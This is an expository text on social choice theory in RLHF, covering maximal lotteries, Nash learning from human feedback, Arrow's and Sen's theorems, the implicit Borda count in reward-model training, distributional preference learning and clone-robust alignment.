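The main reply to cycles is to stop looking for a single best response and choose a probability distribution over responses. A policy is such a distribution anyway. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea for voting, and Peter Fishburn developed it under the name of maximal lotteries. Halpern and colleagues define them through the majority margin, the share who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$:

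$$M(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y).$$

A distribution $p$ is a maximal lottery if its average margin is at least zero against every possible opponent:

$$\sum_{y} p(y)\,M(y,y') \ge 0 \quad\text{for every response } y'.$$

In other words, if we draw a response from $p$ and compare it with any fixed alternative, a random rater is at least as likely to prefer the drawn response as the alternative. Such a distribution always exists. To see why, picture a game in which two players each choose a response and try to win over a random rater. The game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each player has a randomised strategy that at least breaks even on average.

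The three-way cycle can be solved by hand. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of A, B and C. Every margin in the cycle is $\frac23-\frac13=\frac13$, so the conditions are

$$\text{against A: } \tfrac13(c-b)\ge 0, \qquad \text{against B: } \tfrac13(a-c)\ge 0, \qquad \text{against C: } \tfrac13(b-a)\ge 0.$$

Together they require $c \ge b \ge a \ge c$, so all three probabilities are equal, and the only maximal lottery gives each response a third of the time.

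When the margins differ, the lottery picks each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose the three groups make up 40%, 20% and 40% of the raters, in the order of the table. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The lottery therefore picks C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. C benefits from A's large victory over B because only B beats C, and a player who chose B often would lose heavily to A.

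*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same idea to training language models. The developer replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses at once and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first. Because it has no single score to keep consistent, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

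$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. With one prompt, a finite set of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, this equilibrium is the same as the maximal lottery, as Halpern and colleagues explain. In practice the method includes such a penalty to keep both players near the starting model, which makes the equilibrium unique. Nash-MD, the algorithm in the original paper, trains the policy against a mixture of its current self and the starting model. Its designers tested it on text summarisation.

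An ordinary reward model fitted to the balanced cycle gives all three responses the same score, so the policy keeps the starting model's proportions. This result is sensitive to sampling noise. If chance in the sample puts A's score 0.1 above the others, training with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies A's odds against each of them by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

Liu and colleagues present the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but without the drift penalty it happens only when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is one, the equilibrium always gives that response. In the first job-offer example, 55 of 100 raters preferred the firm answer to each alternative, so the other 45 would never get the reply they wanted. Even in a cycle, the equilibrium can leave out a response. Liu and colleagues construct a cycle of four responses in which the equilibrium gives three of them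 a third of the time each and never gives the fourth, although two thirds of raters prefer the fourth to one of the other three.

### What randomising costs

On average, a maximal lottery at least ties any alternative, but a user receives only one response. Whichever response is drawn in the balanced cycle, there is another that two thirds of the raters prefer. Two people who ask the same question may get different kinds of advice, and so may one person who asks twice. This matters little for a poem, but users who ask about a medicine or a legal deadline can reasonably expect the model to behave the same way each time, and developers need many samples to test what it does.

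A small change in opinion can also make the probabilities jump. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and 51% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery gives A and C just under 49% each and B about 3%. If support for C over A falls to 49%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and its share rises to 100%. A sample of 100 raters is too small to distinguish the two cases. Penalizing drift from the starting model softens the jump but makes the result depend more on that model.

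Near-duplicate responses, which language models often produce, cause another difficulty. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of a response leaves a maximal lottery essentially unchanged, but adding a slightly altered copy can change it, however small the alteration.

A preference model is also harder to work with than a reward model. It makes a separate prediction for each pair of responses, so 100 responses require 4,950 predictions instead of 100 scores, and it can rate a response only relative to another. In return, maximal lotteries come with a guarantee about average welfare, although like every method that uses only pairwise shares, they do not directly account for how strongly people hold their preferences.

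## Arrow's and Sen's theorems applied to raters

Majority voting on pairs can produce a cycle, and the economist Kenneth Arrow studied whether any voting rule could do better. He listed properties that an acceptable rule should have, and in 1951 he proved that no rule has them all when there are three or more options. Several researchers have since applied this theorem, and a related one by Amartya Sen about individual rights, to the training of AI systems.

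### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow assumed a fixed, finite set of raters and a fixed set of options, which each rater ranks, perhaps with ties. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, an aggregation rule should meet five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile.
- Ordering: the result is always complete, so it compares every two options, and transitive, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
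- Unanimity: if every rater strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A against B depends only on how each rater ranks A against B. If two profiles agree on that, they must give the same result for A and B, however much they differ over other options.
- No dictator: there is no rater whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.

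Arrow's theorem states that with at least three options, no aggregation rule meets all five. Any four are compatible, as these examples show.

| Condition broken | Rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority vote, used only for questions of degree such as length | The rule has no answer for profiles that don't fit the pattern |
| Ordering | Majority vote on every pair | Some profiles produce a cycle |
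| Unanimity | A house style that always ranks shorter responses higher | The short response wins even if every rater prefers the long one |
| Independence | Borda count | A change in the position of C can reverse A and B |
| No dictator | Copying one expert's ranking | Nobody else can overrule the expert |

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a rater places below it. In the original job-offer example, A is the firm answer, B is the balanced answer, and C is a rambling version of B. Of the 100 raters, 55 ranked A over B over C, and 45 ranked B over C over A. B wins with 145 points to A's 110. Suppose the 45 now decide that rambling is worse than bluntness and rank B over A over C. A rises to 155 points and overtakes B, although no rater has changed their mind about whether A or B is better.

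Ordinary rating practice can come close to dictatorship in Arrow's sense. When OpenAI had a single contractor rank the responses to a prompt, that contractor was the dictator for that prompt, at least until the reward model averaged the ranking with other contractors' rankings for similar prompts.

### Why the conditions conflict

The proof relies on decisive groups of raters. A group is decisive for A over B if the collective ranking places A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A to B, whatever the other raters think. By unanimity, the group of all raters is decisive for every pair. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more raters contains a smaller decisive group. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls the proof's two steps field expansion and group contraction.

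Field expansion shows that a group with power over the ranking of one pair has power over the ranking of every pair. Suppose a group gets A ranked above B even when everyone outside the group prefers B to A. Now suppose the members rank A over B over C, and everyone else ranks B above both A and C.

1. The group gets its way, so A ranks above B.
2. Every rater prefers B to C, so by unanimity B ranks above C.
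3. By transitivity, A ranks above C.

The outsiders may rank A and C however they like, and by independence only the rankings of A against C can affect the result. The group is therefore decisive for A over C. If the members instead rank C over A over B, and the outsiders place A below both C and B, the same reasoning makes the group decisive for C over B. Repeating these two steps shows that the group is decisive for every pair.

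For group contraction, divide a decisive group into two parts and consider the profile that produced the three-way cycle:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A, B, C |
| Second part of the group | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

The whole group prefers B to C, so B ranks above C. If A also ranks above C, the ranking matches the first part's preference against all other raters, since only the first part prefers A to C. By field expansion, the first part is then decisive for every pair. If A does not rank above C, then B must rank above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so it is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and we can keep dividing until one rater is left, who is a dictator. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that this last step works because the number of raters is finite.

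Arrow's theorem depends heavily on independence, which turns the result in one chosen profile into a power that a group holds in every profile. Transitivity matters too, but relaxing it helps little. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, the remaining conditions permit only oligarchies, in which a group gets its way whenever its members agree and each member can block any strict ranking they oppose. A reward model could not have intransitive ties anyway, because equality between scores is always transitive.

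### Sen's theorem on private choices

Some decisions seem to belong to one person. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970), the example is whether to sleep on one's back or one's belly, which society should leave to the sleeper even if a nosy majority objects. Sen's theorem concerns rules that must choose at least one option, whatever the profile, under two requirements:

- Unanimity: the rule does not choose an option if everyone prefers some other available option to it.
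- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a pair of options over which they are decisive, so that the rule never chooses the one they like less when the other is available.

No rule can satisfy both the Pareto principle and minimal liberalism for every profile of preferences. Stanford's textbook chapter illustrates this with a controversial book and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

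| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude gets to decide whether Prude reads the book and would rather nobody read it, so the rule can't choose "Prude reads it" when "nobody reads it" is available. Lewd gets the same choice about Lewd's own reading and would rather read the book than have nobody read it, which excludes "nobody reads it". Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so unanimity excludes "Lewd reads it", and no option remains.

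The conflict arises only if people care about what others read, but it does not require independence or transitivity. The Stanford chapter calls such preferences nosy and counts the wish that other people not see bomb-building instructions as one of them. Few would call receiving those instructions a private matter, so the claim to a right should give way in that case. With novels, it seems more reasonable to disregard the nosy preference, which means giving up unanimity. The theorem does not specify which matters are private, so someone has to decide that before applying it.

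### Mishra's argument against universal alignment

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023), both theorems support a conclusion about RLHF. The argument has these steps:

1. RLHF combines the preferences of many raters, so it uses some voting rule.
2. A democratic rule should meet Arrow's conditions. None does, so no rule is uniquely right.
3. A democratic rule should also respect each user's private preferences. By Sen's theorem, it can do so for at most one person.
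4. Therefore no democratic procedure can align one AI system with everyone.
5. Developers should therefore disclose their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users.

Some standard versions of RLHF do apply a voting rule. They implicitly use the Borda count, a result that Conitzer and colleagues credit to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023). The inference from Arrow's theorem is weaker, because the Borda count gives every rater the same weight, which is what Mishra takes democracy to mean. The Borda count also respects unanimity but violates independence, which restricts the information a rule may use and is not obviously a democratic norm. A rule can therefore treat raters equally, but not while meeting all of Arrow's other conditions.

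A better argument that no rule is uniquely right is that reasonable rules disagree. In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three responses 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 2 wins if we count first places. If we instead eliminate response 3, which has the fewest first places, response 1 wins the runoff by 55% to 45%. (Mishra's text swaps the two winners.) The head-to-head majorities form a cycle, so no response beats both of the others.

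The step that relies on Sen has more serious problems. Mishra imagines two raters and three outputs about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not, and (3) its agenda is too complicated for either label. Rater A ranks these 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra finds an inconsistency, but choosing output 2 violates none of Sen's conditions. B decides between 2 and 3 and prefers 2, and unanimity doesn't apply to 1 and 2 because the raters disagree about them. Reproducing Sen's conflict would require B to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3 and A to decide between 1 and 3.

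Even in that corrected version, what a shared chatbot tells everyone about a party is hardly private to one rater. Giving raters equal weight also rules out minimal liberalism, even without Sen's theorem. If rater A decides how some pair is ranked and rater B disagrees, swapping their ballots changes the result, so their votes do not count equally. A developer who wants both equality and private choice has to take private matters out of the vote, for example by letting each user choose whether the chatbot swears. Sen's conflict can then return only if users have preferences about one another's settings and the developer insists on respecting them.

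One model cannot give every user exactly what they want, because two users may want opposite answers to the same prompt. Mishra grants that this conclusion may seem obvious. But neither Arrow's nor Sen's theorem rules out a model that falls short of everyone's ideal and is still a compromise they accept.

Mishra suggests that developers disclose their voting rule in a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model. This recommendation is sound because the choice of rule can change the winner. Few developers pick a rule explicitly, so to make the disclosure useful, they would have to report which responses the raters compared, how many people judged each pair, and how the developer combined the labels.

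Narrower groups are a less certain remedy. Arrow's theorem applies even to two raters, so a small group avoids the problem only if its members' preferences are sufficiently alike. Splitting users by country would not ensure this, because opinions overlapped so much in the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could form groups after collecting feedback. They also warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and conflict with each other, and that a government may need one system for all its citizens.

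### When raters see only a few responses

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) object to applying voting theory to RLHF unchanged. In an election, all voters can rank the same short list of candidates. In RLHF, each rater compares a few responses out of an unlimited number, different raters see different ones, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has seen. They compare this to an election that has to rate future candidates as well as current ones.

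Their alternative represents each response, together with its prompt, as a list of features $a$, and each rater $i$ as a list of weights $\theta_i$. The rater's score is the weighted sum $\langle\theta_i,a\rangle$. They then restate the voting conditions in terms of scores. Unanimity, for instance, requires that if every rater in the population scores $a$ above $a'$ by more than some margin $\varepsilon$, the reward model does too, even for responses outside the training data.

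This is a better description of RLHF, but it doesn't remove Arrow's problem. If three responses do not lie on a straight line in feature space, each possible ranking of them results from some set of weights. The domain is then unrestricted for those three responses, and a rule that uses only rankings can't meet Arrow's other four conditions. The raters' limited view makes the task harder because it gives the rule less information than Arrow allowed.

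Using scores instead of rankings might remove the problem. In their version of the Condorcet condition, Dai and Fleisig average the score differences across raters and say that this captures majority preference. But if 55 raters score A one point above B and 45 score B two points above A, the average favours B by 0.35 points even though the majority prefers A. Their condition therefore depends on total strength of preference, and it makes sense only if one rater's points are comparable with another's.

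Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, studies rules that receive only a random sample of individual preferences on individual issues and must produce a ranking for every issue. If each issue has three or more possible outcomes, and the rule may return any combination of rankings, no rule satisfies probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence along with a convergence condition. A second theorem covers cases in which only some combinations are possible, and there the impossibility comes from a cyclic structure among them. Results similar to Arrow's therefore hold in the setting where Dai and Fleisig expect differences.

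Qiu shows that when every issue has only two outcomes, majority voting with a large enough sample comes close to the greatest agreement with the population that any permitted output could achieve. The sample must be larger if the range of permitted outputs is more flexible. Qiu cites pairwise AI feedback as a case with two outcomes, but pairs that share a response are not separate issues for a reward model. In the balanced three-way cycle, a rule that could decide each pair separately would agree with raters 67% of the time, while the best consistent ranking agrees only 56% of the time.

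### Letting other options count

Conitzer and colleagues treat Arrow's theorem as a guide to choosing among rules. They conclude from later research that a rule that uses only rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes. The Borda count does this in a limited way. According to the Stanford chapter, it meets a weaker condition under which the choice between two options may also depend on how many other options each rater places between them.

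There is a good argument for using this information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie points out that some of the options Arrow calls "irrelevant" are relevant. Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 US presidential election, so it is odd to insist that voters' opinions of him can have no bearing on the ranking of Bush and Gore. Similarly, the 45 raters in the job-offer example rank the firm answer below even a rambling one, which is some evidence that they strongly dislike it.

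Unlike the candidates on a ballot, though, the responses usually come from the developer's own model. C is a near-copy of B, and every rater ranks the two next to each other. A wins by 55 to 45 without C, but the Borda count picks B when C is included, so generating one extra version of the balanced answer reverses the result. Conitzer and colleagues consider protection against such clones important for chatbots, because near-identical responses are common. Giving up independence is the most practical escape when only rankings are available, but a developer who does so needs some control over which responses raters compare.

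### Limiting the possible preferences

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to drop unrestricted domain and assume single-peaked preferences. For example, each rater might have an ideal response length and prefer a response less the further it is from that length. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always produces an ordering, with the median voter's ideal at the top.

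Suppose 40% of raters rank three response lengths short, medium, long, 35% rank them long, medium, short, and 25% rank them medium, short, long. Medium beats short by 60% to 40% and long by 65% to 35%, and short beats long by 65% to 35%. The majority ranking is therefore medium, short, long, which is consistent and puts the compromise first. When the number of raters is even, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive, but the developer can prevent this by adding one fixed, single-peaked ballot that no rater cast.

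Length, formality and reading level may well fit this pattern, at least for a given prompt. Whole responses are less likely to, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about a single pair for several reasons. If two responses differ in length, tone and willingness to answer, raters can weigh those attributes differently, so a single line may not fit all the raters. Arrow's theorem applies again once there are three responses that raters might rank in any order.

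A developer who has collected some rankings can check whether they are single-peaked, though future prompts may raise different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern. This could help when a group meets to choose principles for a constitution, but contractors who work alone labeling responses don't deliberate.

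### Asking for more than a ranking

Arrow's framework takes only rankings as input, because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. If raters grade each response instead, a rule can satisfy all five of his conditions, restated for grades. With an odd number of raters, one such rule ranks responses by their median grades. It satisfies independence because a response's median does not depend on the grades other responses receive.

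But raters may not mean the same thing by a grade. Suppose the 55 call A good and B acceptable, while the 45 call A terrible and B good. A's median is good and B's is acceptable, so A wins. Now suppose ten of the 55 are harsher graders, who call A poor and B terrible. A's median falls to poor while B's stays acceptable, so B wins, even though all ten still prefer A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if raters' thresholds can differ this much, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

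Numerical scores do not by themselves avoid Arrow's impossibility. Sen showed that an impossibility remains even if we can measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another on that person's own scale, unless we can also compare the scales. Assuming that raters' scales are comparable is demanding for AI feedback, because a rater who moves a slider from 40 to 80 may care less about the difference than one who moves it from 60 to 65. Clear definitions of each grade and shared practice examples could make the scales more comparable for accuracy or adherence to instructions. They are less likely to do so for religion or politics, where raters may agree on what "very important" means and still have no common unit for how much they care.

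## The voting rule hidden in reward model training

A reward model turns pairwise comparisons into a score for each response. The order of these scores follows a voting rule that few developers have deliberately chosen. If each response can receive any score and there are enough comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count. On a scale from 0 to 1, a response's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly drawn competitor.

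Halpern and colleagues trace the algebra to 1929, when Ernst Zermelo worked out how to rate players from their tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to reward models trained on the judgements of people who disagree.

### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

Take one prompt with $n$ responses, and suppose that raters compare every pair equally often and very many times. For two responses $y$ and $z$, let $d = r(y) - r(z)$ be the gap between their scores. The pair contributes this much to the average logistic loss:

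$$\ell = -P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma(d) \;-\; P(z \succ y)\,\log\sigma(-d).$$

The proof finds the scores at which the total loss stops falling.

1. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, which equals $\sigma(-t)$. Raising $r(y)$ raises $d$ by the same amount, so
$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r(y)} = -P(y \succ z)\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big) + P(z \succ y)\,\sigma(d).$$
2. If there are no ties, $P(z \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ z)$. The products cancel, which leaves
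$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r(y)} = \sigma(d) - P(y \succ z).$$
This is the share that the model predicts for $y$ minus the share that $y$ really gets.
3. At the minimum, these errors must add up to zero over all of $y$'s competitors:
$$\sum_{z \ne y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \ne y}P(y \succ z) = (n-1)\,\mathrm{Borda}(y).$$
4. Add $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides, as if $y$ had also tied with itself. The left side is now $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z \sigma(t-r(z))$ runs over all $n$ responses, so
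$$f\big(r(y)\big) = (n-1)\,\mathrm{Borda}(y) + \tfrac12.$$

The function $f$ is the same for every response and always rises with $t$, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The third step shows that the fit reproduces each response's average win rate, although it can get every individual contest wrong. The proof also assumes that the loss has a minimum. If every rater prefers every response in one set to every response outside it, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two groups' scores widens, so no finite scores minimise it. A small penalty on large scores restores a minimum, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores still rank the responses in Borda order.

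### The job-offer example

In the original example, 55 raters rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A. The table gives the scores, with A's score fixed at zero.

| Response | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A, firm | (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55 | 0 |
| B, balanced | (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C, rambling | (0.45 + 0) / 2 = 0.225 | −0.99 |

These scores predict that 37% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer A to C. The two predictions average 55%, as the proof requires, but the true figure is 55% in each contest. B gets the highest score even though a majority ranks A first, which makes A the Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which three of five people rank blue first but the Borda count picks red, and calls the result counterintuitive.

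If the developer leaves out C, only the 55–45 contest remains and A scores 0.2 above B. Policy training magnifies the difference between the two cases. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the odds of A against B by about 7 when C is absent, and the odds of B against A by about 200 when C is present.

### The target depends on which responses were sampled

C need not be present or absent altogether, since what matters is how often it turns up. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison from a pool in which A, B and C have shares $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$. If we count a response drawn against itself as a tie, the Borda scores are

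$$\mathrm{Borda}(A) = 0.5\,w_A + 0.55\,w_B + 0.55\,w_C, \qquad \mathrm{Borda}(B) = 0.45\,w_A + 0.5\,w_B + w_C.$$

B comes out ahead when $0.45\,w_C > 0.05\,(w_A + w_B)$, that is, when C makes up more than 10% of the pool. This can happen even if nobody prefers C to B, as in the example. Adding raters or comparisons does not help, because the threshold already assumes unlimited data. Because the result depends on C's share of the pool, it violates Arrow's independence condition, and changing the model's sampling settings can change the target.

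The response that training favors can change from one round to the next. Suppose the starting model gives the three responses equally often, and the developer trains it on the fitted scores with $\beta = 0.5$. The trained model gives B 72% of the time, A 25% and C 3%. If raters then compare its fresh responses, C falls below the threshold and A becomes the top response. This happens even though the raters' preferences stay the same, because the first round succeeded in making C, the rambling answer, rare.

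### Taking a majority vote first

A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model applies a different rule. Every pooled win probability becomes 1 or 0, so the average in the proof becomes the share of competitors that a response beats. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C none, so A comes first. A Condorcet winner always comes first under the Copeland rule because it wins every contest. (These are labels for which no finite minimum exists, so the fit needs the penalty on large scores.)

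*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward modelling in general to finding a Copeland winner. By the theorem, this comparison holds only if the developer takes majority votes first. The paper also notes that Copeland winners are often not unique, so noise in the data breaks the tie. In the balanced three-way cycle, for instance, each response wins one contest, so all three tie.

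Small panels fall between the two rules. Suppose the reward model learns from many panels of the same size, each of which casts one majority vote on one pair. Let $q$ be the chance that a panel prefers A to B, which is also the chance that it prefers A to C. A's Borda score is then $q$ and B's is $1 - q/2$, so A overtakes B only when $q$ exceeds two thirds. With raters split 55 to 45, a panel of 17 favours A 66.3% of the time and a panel of 19 does so 67.1% of the time. The reward model therefore scores the balanced answer higher with panels of 17 and the firm one higher with panels of 19. A developer is unlikely to choose the panel size with this effect in mind.

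### What an average win rate leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. It may be the rater's identity, mood or income, or the criterion the rater was applying. In their opening example, a company has a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority benefits slightly, but students who needed the grant may never hear of it.

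With only two responses, one with the information and one without, Borda and Copeland both pick the majority's choice, so this example is an objection to relying on comparisons alone. One of their proofs gives an example that is a problem for Borda specifically. Suppose response X is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the other 40%. Response Y is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the remaining 10%, all of whom get nothing from X. Response Z is worth 2 to everyone. X has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z, and it beats each of them with 60% of the vote. But Y's Borda score is 0.65 and X's is 0.60, so the reward model ranks Y first.

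This happens because each rater contributes only the proportion of competing responses that they rank below a given response. If the 60% who value X at 10 had valued it at 3.1, the result would have been the same. Limiting the influence of strong preferences also has an advantage, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, because a rule that gave extreme preferences full weight could let a small, fervent group determine the model's behaviour.

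### Mixing two criteria in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context in practice on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Because the type of prompt revealed which criterion applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt type no longer revealed it. The relabeling made the conflict between the criteria sharper than in the original data. It also added noise, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when both used the same criterion.

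They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response in 52% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 4%, and one trained on both did so in 25%. The researchers attribute the 25% rate to Borda-style averaging, in which a harmful response can make up for being unsafe by being much more helpful than a refusal.

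Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version estimates a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response and predicts comparisons by

$$P(y \succ z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Both aim to capture disagreement that would persist with unlimited data. A developer can then rank responses by a cautious score, for which the researchers used the bottom 1% point of each distribution. A response with a high average but a wide spread does badly on this measure.

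| Model trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution helped only when the models ranked responses by the cautious score. When they ranked by average score, both versions did worse than the standard model. With only 187 pairs, the cautious score reduced bad choices from 47 to 25 in the better version and to 38 in the other. The researchers tested only reward models, so the experiment does not show how a chatbot trained on the cautious scores would behave.

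The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores the responses account for. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, this proportion was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for the mixture. The proportion was also lower for the mixture in the version with ten levels, but that version gave 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone. A developer can therefore learn little from a single value about whether a dataset mixes criteria without a purer dataset to compare it with.

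A cautious score is another rule for pooling preferences, and it nearly gives a veto to whoever objects most. That seems right when the objection is that a response helps someone commit a crime. It is harder to defend for the job-offer question, where any answer with a definite view would have a wide spread. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a reward model that estimated variances could also only weakly distinguish the pairs that divided raters, so the veto may often block the wrong responses.

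### Near-copies

Clones distort Borda scores because each copy counts as another competitor. In the job-offer example, suppose the model produces several versions of the rambling answer C, every rater ranks them all where they ranked C, and raters compare every pair equally often.

| Versions of C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Fitted lead of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
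| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1.86 |

With five versions of C, the reward model predicts that 86% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. B gains because all raters prefer it to every version of C, while only 55% prefer A to each. A would still win here under majority voting on each pair, but clones can also change the winner under the Copeland rule. If we add an exact copy of B to the balanced cycle, A beats both copies and wins outright.

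Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define the property that the standard fit lacks. A training procedure is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ with the following property. Whenever we add a response $y'$ within $\varepsilon$ of an existing response $y$, the new scores $r'$ satisfy

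$$|r'(y') - r'(y)| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \;\text{ for every earlier response } z.$$

The comparisons must match the population's true shares both before and after the copy is added, to rule out sampling error. This condition is stricter than the usual one in voting, which only requires the winner to stay the same. The job-offer example violates the stricter condition because adding a second version of C raises B's lead from 0.53 to 1.00, and making the copy more exact doesn't shrink the change.

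Their solution gives each response a weight $w(y)$ according to how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the set. The weighted loss is

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y \ne z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large scores. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of a square, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third gives the two neighbours a combined weight of 0.42. The pair counts for slightly more than the single response did, where the standard fit would have counted it twice. If raters' own scores change gradually across the space, the weighted fit is robust in the sense defined above.

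It ranks responses by their average win rate against competitors weighted by $w$, so the 10% threshold from the job-offer example applies again. B wins if the versions of C together represent more than a tenth of the response space, and A wins if they represent less. The number of versions hardly matters any more. But as Halpern and colleagues put it, the designer, who no longer has to find duplicates, must specify when responses count as close. A measure based on length would put the rambling answers far from B, while one based on content would put them next to it, and the two measures could pick different winners.

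In a small test, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model scored the romantic descriptions highest, but after they added near-copies to the dataset, it scored the art descriptions highest. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores both times. The researchers designed the test to show the problem and do not claim that it measures how common clones are. Their theorem also assumes many comparisons of each pair, whereas a new response may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first, which again requires a measure of similarity.

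### The case for Borda

The Borda score rewards responses that do well against many alternatives. Halpern and colleagues describe its typical winner as a compromise to which no group strongly objects, which is attractive in a model that gives everyone the same answer. In the job-offer example that compromise is B, whereas majority rule would pick the first choice of the 55 even if B were a close second for them.

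There is also a practical argument for Borda over other voting rules that give points for each place in a rater's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only one of these rules that a developer can compute from pairwise shares. For example, suppose two raters rank three responses A, B, C and C, B, A. They split evenly on every pair, and so do two raters who rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. A rule that gives extra points for first place would treat A differently in the two cases, but the comparison data are identical. The argument doesn't favour Borda over Copeland, maximal lotteries or other rules based on pairwise shares, which a developer with anonymous comparisons could also use.

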